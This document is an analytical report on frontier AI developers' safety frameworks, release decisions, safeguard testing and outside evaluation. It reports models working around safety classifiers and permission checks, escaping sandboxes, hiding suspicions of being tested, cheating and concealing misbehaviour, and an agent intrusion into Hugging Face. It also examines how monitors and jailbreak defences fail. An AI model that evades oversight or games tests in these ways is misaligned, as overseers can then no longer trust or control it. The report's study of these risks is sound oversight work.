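Anthropic also asks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's AI development. Faster research could bring new dangers before the company has safeguards for them. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher. A model could reach it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

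A doubling in the pace of development is hard to detect because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have moved without AI. Anthropic compares its models with human researchers, keeps internal measures of acceleration, and tracks an index of its models' overall capability. If new models rise above the earlier trend, development has probably sped up. More computing power or staff could have the same effect, so Anthropic has to estimate how much of the change is due to AI. For Opus 5.5, its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and it considered the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

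Anthropic can assess a less capable model by comparing it with a stronger one that it has already assessed. It ruled out its research threshold for Claude Sonnet 5 because that model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This works if the finding on Mythos 5 was right and the tests cover the abilities that matter. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts such comparisons, provided that a lower price and greater speed do not change the answer. The review's stronger objection is that the tests of autonomy are saturated, which leaves Anthropic relying on impressions. An error about the strongest model would then affect the judgement of every model that Anthropic clears by comparison with it.

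Outside tests give some support to Anthropic's finding. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, an AI research and development competition, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's statement that external testing was consistent with its finding accurately describes that work, but it does not mean METR confirmed the finding.

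METR later estimated the acceleration itself in a report of 5 November, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to. According to thezvi, METR put it at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3 times. Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, after finding that the model did not cross the threshold. thezvi argues that Anthropic could not say this with confidence given METR's report. METR's figure, however, refers to a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

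An estimate of 1.9 with a range that extends to 3 neither establishes nor rules out a doubling, and Anthropic's test also requires the acceleration to last. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, not being able to rule out a threshold was enough to bring in the stricter safeguards. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, explains that the later version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets Anthropic weigh conflicting evidence but makes it harder for an outsider to tell which result would have changed the finding.

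### Whether the safeguards hold

If a developer treats a model as having a dangerous capability, it must then estimate how much of that capability an attacker could use. OpenAI first lists the ways in which a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure their effectiveness, and the level they must reach. It might argue, for example, that attackers cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitors will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Attack tests help assess the claim about refusals, detection rates the claim about monitors, and customer checks the claim about access.

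In attack tests, the most worrying finding is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many kinds of harmful request. Somebody trying to make a weapon needs answers to a long series of questions, so a trick that works only once is much less useful. *GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI opened a bounty programme for GPT-5.5 in which selected researchers could submit universal jailbreaks. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity and reported no evidence of a critical one for either Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1. These searches are harder to interpret than the 20 failed break-ins, because the attacks testers try are not a random sample of what attackers will invent.

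To allow for this uncertainty, Anthropic widened the safety margin by setting the classifiers on both models (automatic filters for dangerous requests) to block some harmless requests as well. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks can't confirm this because blocks would also fall if the filters had begun to miss dangerous requests. Only attack tests on the new filters can show whether that has happened.

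Developers can measure a detection rate for their monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after it answers. On Fable 5, the system found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison leaves out any harmful conversation that both systems missed. A jailbreak that gets Claude to treat a dangerous request as harmless might also keep it from flagging the conversation.

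Even a 1% false-positive rate can create a lot of work. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that the monitor flags 78 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It would wrongly flag 999 conversations, so only about one alert in 14 would be real. A developer therefore needs enough reviewers, or a further automatic check, before it can count the monitor as protection.

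Safeguards can make up for each other's failures. If filters stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a monitor caught 94% of the rest, only three attempts in 1,000 would escape both. This assumes that the monitor does not miss the same attempts as the filters, but a well-disguised request could easily get past both. Timing also matters. Anthropic's self-assessment flags a conversation for later review and does not block the answer, so it can help stop a long project but not a single harmful reply.

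### How the model behaves, and whether it knows it is in a test

Filters against misuse offer little protection against a model that misbehaves on its own, so developers also assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's largest alignment test is an automated behavioural audit that puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and acknowledges that the testing "still has limits".

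Evidence also comes from real use. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, in very rare cases, launching other agents with those checks switched off. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. But other tests gave weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor than earlier models. It was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected.

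After the summer's sandbox escapes, Anthropic tested its models for this behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
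| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With about 1,800 scenarios, a rate near 3% has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, so Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have effectively the same rate. The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance.

The test result might still overstate the improvement because of evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that stays inside the sandbox only because it suspects a test may not stay within its limits in a real company's network.

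Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test very often for this effect to account for the whole improvement. As a rough calculation, suppose that it never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and otherwise leaves as often as Mythos 5.1 did, in 21% of scenarios. It would then have to suspect a test in about 85% of scenarios to bring its overall rate down to the published 3.1%. If it suspected a test in only half of them, and never left the sandbox in those, its rate in the other half would be 6.2%, which is double the published figure but still far below 21%.

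Researchers can easily count a model's suspicions that it is being tested only when the model voices them. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 looked better than Opus 4.5. But thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage on further analysis, inside and outside Anthropic, which suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. The count is therefore a minimum, and a fall in it may mean only that the model has stopped voicing its suspicions.

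One of several partial remedies is to find the activity inside the model that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and rerun the test. If the model then behaves worse, the original score was too favourable. The method works only if developers find the right activity and suppress nothing else that affects the behaviour. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic draws on such interpretability research for Mythos 5.2, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

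Transcripts of real work are probably the most useful of these, because a model doing an ordinary job has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI's replays of past sessions apply the same idea. But ordinary work rarely gives a model a chance to do something catastrophic, so developers still have to stage the situations they fear most. Outside testers can bring scenarios that differ from the developer's own, but the model may still suspect a test. METR, for example, also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

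Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected incidents and shared them. METR found this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks no traditional pre-release test could settle whether it had, and says that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

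### Residual risk

To judge residual risk, a developer has to consider what the model can do, how it behaves, what safeguards are in place and who will have access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Mythos relaxes these limits for organisations that Anthropic has approved. The residual risk therefore differs even though the model's underlying ability is the same. Fable's risk depends mainly on whether the filters withstand attack, while Mythos's depends more on whether Anthropic approves the right organisations and whether they keep their access secure.

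OpenAI requires a written assessment of residual risk before it releases a model that has reached a High threshold, but its framework sets no numerical limit on that risk. Reviewers also consider the risk that other companies' models already create. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

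In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic sets out its reasoning about misaligned models as a chain of claims, much like a safety case. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive is very unlikely. It then considers whether its protections would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. It thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is hidden and pervasive.

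The argument about that danger therefore relies heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, a study of how it trained the current ones, and the alignment assessment. Evaluation awareness weakens the alignment assessment in particular, and Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

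In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The audit scores alone would not have suggested this change, since Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Later that month Opus 5.5 had the best audit results of any model to date, and Anthropic left the rating at low. It was right to be cautious, because the incidents had revealed behaviour that it had not expected from models with good audit scores.

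## Who decides on release inside the company

Once a developer has estimated a model's residual risk, someone has to decide whether to accept it or hold the model back. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, senior executives make that decision, with specialists advising them and a board overseeing them. The specialists can rarely stop a release that the executives want, so any check on the executives depends largely on what the board learns and how soon.

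### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff compile the automated test results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group uses this report to judge whether the model has crossed a High or Critical threshold. If it has, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers the chosen safeguards, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. This second report should also note any weaknesses in the information.

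The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Suppose a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, and testers have found a jailbreak that gets past its filters. The group might recommend that only vetted laboratories get access until engineers fix the filters. OpenAI asks the group to keep such recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

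The framework covers a new or updated deployment only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A second model with the same abilities may therefore rely largely on the first one's safeguards. An unchanged model can need a new review if OpenAI wants to let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Either step could let a customer remove protections that the old report relied on. In doubtful cases, the advisory group decides whether the framework applies.

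The group's recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they name. Leadership makes every final decision on release and accepts any residual risk. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a launch by dragging out its review.

Leadership also appoints the group's chair, who has the final say within the group, and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who often recommended delay could lose the seat within a year, and the framework doesn't require leadership to give a reason. The arrangement does make responsibility clear, because the chief executive can't claim that a committee made the choice if a release goes badly. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and launch dates, so the advisers are most likely to meet resistance when a delay would be expensive.

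The main check on the chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reports that the committee became an independent oversight body in 2024, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

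The committee's power to reverse a release decision is useful only if the committee hears about a problem early enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require its approval before each release. If directors learn of a dispute the day before a launch, they have little time to examine the evidence. Reversing the decision after the launch may achieve little, especially if OpenAI has published the model's weights and outsiders have copied them.

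Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. For major launches, the company promises to tell the public about its tests, the results and its reasons for release. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders may never learn if leadership overruled it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 also requires the company to justify in writing why it accepts the risks of the models the framework covers. The company must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. For instance, if it accepted a risk because only 50 vetted organisations had access, it should reconsider that decision if it plans to admit 5,000. The directors of OpenAI Ireland also oversee these risks to meet the company's European obligations.

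### The unfinished rewrite

After the Hugging Face attack and the early tests of Astra, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Free Press Journal adds that much of the existing document dated back to 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November, so the April 2025 text is still the latest public account of who decides on release.

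The text of OpenAI's framework is weakest for the most dangerous models. OpenAI promises to halt further development of any model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. It also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI has since rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and released it.

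OpenAI tightened its security rules for Astra in August, but its public framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. Outsiders therefore have no list in the framework for checking whether Astra met the company's requirements for a Critical model.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has moved much of its reasoning from individual launches to periodic risk reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, calls for a report every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

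The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects the company's plans to develop or release models. They then send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Sending the comments is a good rule because it lets directors see the critics' objections as well as the final text, although they normally see these after the decision.

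The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves if marginal risk plays a "major role" in Anthropic's case for going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much of it. Requiring outside approval here is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure could easily persuade itself of such an argument. But someone must first decide whether the argument's role is "major", and the policy leaves such judgement calls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose decision the rule is meant to check.

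Many models launch between two risk reports, and the officer approves relevant releases on the basis of Anthropic's risk assessments. If a new public model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis at release. For a model that only staff use, it allows itself 30 days to publish one after finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Employees could therefore use such a model for weeks before the public hears about the possible risks. In the next risk report, Anthropic must review how it made the decision and assess whether the decision still seems reasonable.

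The officer also proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation and receives complaints that someone has broken it. That is a lot of power for one employee, and Anthropic partly offsets it. Staff can complain anonymously and can take a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member, and the board receives quarterly updates on all complaints.

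At least 200 Anthropic employees also receive the complete risk report and can object if the public version leaves out something important. Before July, Anthropic had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, but the policy gives the Trust no vote on an ordinary release (Anthropic, 2026).

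### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. The policy now separates the safety measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the more demanding set unilaterally.

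Anthropic argued that a careful developer's pause could leave the world less safe. If others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern what it calls a "highly capable" model, one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research:

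- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

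Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and all but one of the three have strong safeguards. Anthropic has made no promise to wait if that one is a competitor, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. The same is true if Anthropic can't tell how good that competitor's safeguards are. This gap is serious because the pressure to release is greatest in a close race.

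By November 2026, Anthropic had not found that any of its models crossed the research threshold, so the promises could have mattered only if the company expected to build such a model soon.

Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and its six-week delay to pre-training shows that it sometimes does. A voluntary pause can protect people just as well as a promised one. But under the old policy, an employee or trustee who wanted a pause could argue that inadequate safeguards required the company to stop, whereas now they may have to persuade the chief executive that stopping is a good idea.

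The old promise was also less firm than it sounds, since Anthropic itself judged which safeguards were adequate. A company might well abandon an unconditional pledge once keeping it meant falling behind, so a weaker promise that it will keep is better. But the new promises would be more convincing if they also applied when the race between developers is close.

### Meta's executives and Google DeepMind's councils

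Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* divides the work into three stages: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. Before there is a finished model to test, staff write down what they expect it to be able to do, how much computing power it will need and how Meta plans to release it. They then choose a reference class, a set of comparable models from Meta and other companies, and track the new model's progress against it. If the model is much better at programming than expected, for example, this can trigger tests of its hacking ability.

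In the second stage, Meta usually tests a version of the model without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to rate the model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. Meta may release a high-risk model only with safeguards that it has shown reduce the risk to the moderate level. For a critical-risk model, Meta must also keep catastrophic risks within acceptable levels to continue development.

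Meta promises to protect the weights of critical models from theft and tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The corresponding rule for high-risk models has no such qualification. Under this wording, the company could cite cost as a reason for weaker security on its most dangerous models.

In the final stage of Meta's framework, research or product staff review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields as needed. The Chief AI Officer or the Director can then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The Director works under the officer, so the officer probably makes the final decision in practice, but Meta should make the two passages consistent.

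At Meta, the same two executives therefore rate a model's risk and decide whether to release it. At OpenAI, the advisory group gives its own view of the risk before leadership decides. A Meta executive who wants to launch a model can instead give it a lower risk rating, which would be harder to notice than overruling an adviser. The best protection against this is publication, because Meta must justify the rating, describe the tests and explain the decision in the preparedness reports that accompany its releases.

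Meta can try a new model on a limited percentage of its users before that report appears. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta first carries out a preliminary assessment. It publishes the findings only with the wider release.

Meta's board oversees the company's product and regulatory compliance. Meta is also still developing a protocol for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. Those reports will go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director as well as to an internal governance team, so an employee who thinks the two executives wrongly approved a model would be complaining partly to them. Anthropic handles this better by having a board member receive complaints about its own officer.

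Google DeepMind gives committees a more formal role. When a model reaches an alert threshold under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the response plan. Because the company needs their approval, they can hold up a plan they consider too weak, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. But their members still work for the company, and committee approval makes it harder to say which person accepted the risk.

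### When a competitor releases first

Under the conditions described earlier, OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker requirements. OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done and share information to show that its own safeguards remain stronger.

OpenAI's clause on rival releases lets it adjust the level of safeguards, but not release a dangerous model merely because someone else has. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

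Version 3.0 made Anthropic's promises to delay depend on competitors from the start, so the company has no fixed requirement to relax. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on the argument that its own models add little to it, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also explain the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own share is small. This is useful because readers could otherwise take a small share to mean that the overall risk is small.

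Meta's definition of critical risk may work in a similar way. A model can be rated critical if it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the risk can't be reduced in the planned release. If a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, Meta might argue that its own did not do so uniquely. The model could still count as high-risk, and Meta would still have to reduce the danger before release.

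The case for such clauses is clearest for misuse. If anyone can already get dangerous biological advice from a competitor's model, strict filters on a second model prevent fewer attacks but still block legitimate researchers, who may move to the less careful company. A public clause also gives people outside the company some warning, whereas a company without one might reinterpret its rules under pressure without telling anyone.

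A second dangerous model adds risk even when one is already available. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on one model and, independently, a 10% chance with another. With access to both, the chance of succeeding at least once is 19%. The true figure would be lower if the same jailbreak tends to work on both models, but the second model still adds risk if it gives the attacker anything the first does not.

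The argument also fails for harm that a model causes on its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the existence of other capable models did not reduce the damage. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to weaken a sandbox, a monitor or the rules for staff use.

Companies keep many details of their safeguards secret, so a developer may have to judge a competitor's protections from a system card and a few tests of its own. The people making that judgement also want to launch their own product. OpenAI's framework requires rigorous confirmation, which helps, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check that confirmation.

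Critics of such clauses can also point to a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company largely determines how much protection everyone gets. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor limits this but does not prevent it. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stopped 80%, that promise alone would let OpenAI drop to 81%. The separate condition that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk might forbid so large a drop, but OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met.

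A better clause would apply only to safeguards against misuse, not to containment or monitoring. It would require approval by the board and the Trust, as Anthropic does, and a public announcement, as OpenAI does. Attackers would still have an extra chance, which is one reason common rules would be better than any company's clause. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

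### Checking that the company follows its own procedure

A well-written procedure can still fail if staff skip steps or nobody notices a mistake. Most developers at least recognise the problem. METR lists accountability, including internal and external oversight, among the common elements of developers' policies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines companies' promises in more detail, scoring twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The criteria adapt risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These principles are a useful standard because those industries have long had to make decisions about rare but catastrophic failures. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so it could not assess the promises that replaced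 the pledge to pause.

An assessment of this kind can show that a framework doesn't specify who may overrule the chief executive, but only someone with access to the company's records can find out whether the chief executive listened to the advisers last month. In many industries, this is the job of internal audit.

Companies often describe their controls as three lines of defence. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks day to day. The second is specialists who set standards and challenge the first line's work. The third is internal auditors, who check the other two and report to the board. An AI developer's evaluators correspond roughly to the first line, and its safety reviewers to the second.

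An auditor might take a sample of past launches and compare the raw test logs with the report that reviewers received, but would not normally vote on a release. The auditor might also check whether the team set its indicative thresholds before it saw the scores and, if the reviewers asked for a stronger filter, whether engineers installed it before launch. A review team is poorly placed to make these checks on its own work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, both reviews releases and oversees the implementation of the framework.

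The Hugging Face attack shows what an audit might catch. An auditor could have compared a list of all runs in which a model used tools with a list of the monitored runs, and might have noticed that some had no monitor. This comparison requires only complete records and someone whose job is to look for gaps, not a forecast of what the models might do.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. The company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The delay hardly matters, but poor elicitation can hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It may have been right, but an auditor who reported to the board would have been better placed to judge.

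The board should appoint the head of audit and be the only body that can dismiss them, so that it regularly receives information that does not pass through the executives whose decisions it oversees. Otherwise the chief executive controls the auditor as well as the advisers.

The companies already have parts of this. Meta's internal governance team comes closest to internal audit, since it periodically reviews risk-management practices and oversees product teams' compliance. Anthropic regularly reviews its own implementation and commissions an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. OpenAI assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months. Its legal department decides which factors the assessment considers, and outside firms audit the company's security.

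Internal auditors need enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad evaluation, but the people who have it mostly work in the teams they would be checking. Auditors also can't tell a company how much risk to accept. If a threshold is wrong, staff can follow every step correctly and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic's outside review has the same limit, since it covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes". Audit is most useful for ensuring that the executives and the board are working from accurate evidence.

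The table compares the procedures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

| Developer | Recommendation | Decision | Override | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, using the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names | The board can reverse a decision; its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports | Tests, results and reasons for major releases, with possible redactions; no promise to publish the group's recommendation |
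| Anthropic | Internal experts draft the risk report; other staff criticise it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk; otherwise they hear after the decision | A redacted risk report every three to six months; a separate analysis for a significantly more capable public model |
| Meta | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed, assess the remaining risk | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk; one passage requires the officer's approval | The board oversees product and regulatory compliance | A preparedness report with the risk rating, test results, safeguards and reasons for release, with possible redactions |

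## Testing by outside evaluators before release

Internal reviewers and auditors work for the company whose models they check, so developers also ask outsiders to test some models. Usually a non-profit or a government institute receives a checkpoint days or weeks before launch, tests it remotely, and reports back while the developer can still change its plans. Before February 2025, UK AISI wrote that the science was too immature for such tests to certify a model as safe, but that they still helped check developers' claims and encouraged developers to take safety seriously.

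### From agreement to publication

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what to test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the right scope depends on what the developer needs. If the evaluator is there to confirm the developer's own work, the Forum suggests rerunning tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. For example, if a developer finds that its model falls just short of automating AI research, another team should repeat those tests. That team needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and almost the same version of the model. Evaluators who review just the developer's methods need only documents. They can find that a biology quiz measures general knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, but they can't tell whether a software bug spoiled the run.

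Evaluators who test a safety claim with their own methods need more time with the model. The Forum thinks confirmation may be enough for a model far below every dangerous threshold, but a model near or above one may also need testing with independent methods.

A second evaluation provides less independent evidence than it seems to when both testers use the same test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI runs a set of 322 virology questions written by the non-profit SecureBio, which also tests the model. If both get the same score, OpenAI probably ran the test properly, but a flaw in the questions would affect both results. Their adjusted scores can also differ because OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, while SecureBio leaves them out. If a model refused 20 of 100 questions and answered 60 of the other 80 correctly, OpenAI would report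 an adjusted score of 80% and SecureBio would report 75%.

Evaluators receive the model late, so they prepare as much as they can beforehand. UK AISI designs its experiments, has them reviewed and drafts its report before it receives the model. This saves time and makes it harder to choose the most striking result afterwards. Evaluators still can't finalise the prompts until they have the model, because the best way to draw out one model's abilities may not work on the next.

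The institute then asks for the version meant for release, a helpful-only version, a way to turn the safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. It also wants regular discussions with the staff who know the model best. Evaluators also need to keep their tests confidential. UK AISI asks for guarantees that the developer will not log its tests, and SecureBio gives companies only summary scores so that they can't train a model to answer particular questions correctly.

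Evaluators usually send preliminary results before they write a full report. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and sent preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later. In that time a developer can tighten a filter or postpone a launch, but it has little time to retrain a model and test it again.

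The developer may also see the evaluator's report before publication. SecureBio, for instance, lets developers point out confidential business information, which it then removes from the public version.

### What evaluators can see and what they can claim

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes an evaluator's access in terms of the model, information about the model, and time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

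With **black-box access**, evaluators send the model prompts and read its output, sometimes including its step-by-step reasoning. They may also get a helpful-only version or be able to switch off the filters. **Grey-box access** also gives evaluators a limited view of the model's workings, shows them the probability it gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and lets them fine-tune it on their own data. **White-box access** lets evaluators inspect and change the model's internal activity and train it towards any objective they choose.

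Token probabilities help evaluators detect rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice test once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095. With token probabilities, the evaluator could read the 0.1% probability directly. The gain is smaller for a long task such as a simulated cyberattack, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the target responds.

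The information a developer shares with an outside evaluator can cover the training data, the tools and settings of the released system, the developer's own tests, and its safeguards. A developer may share as little as confirmation that its internal results are consistent with the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, or as much as complete reports and transcripts. An evaluator could use the transcripts to see whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a software tool crashed.

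Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or for releases that depend on the outside evaluators' results.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the model's reasoning | Outlines of the training data and internal tests; the safeguards and how well filters perform | At least 20 business days | The evaluator found particular dangers, or found no obvious ones |
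| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the developer's test methods and non-public settings | At least 20 business days | A firmer upper estimate of ability; how safeguards hold up against targeted attacks |
| AL3 | White-box, with direct access to the filters | Also full internal reports, details of the data and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate; evidence about hidden abilities and sandbagging; whether the developer's reported results hold up |

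Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 inconsistently. They say it includes at least 20 business days, but also that it leaves too little time to rerun tests or design new ones. The evidence for AL3 comes from openly available models because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

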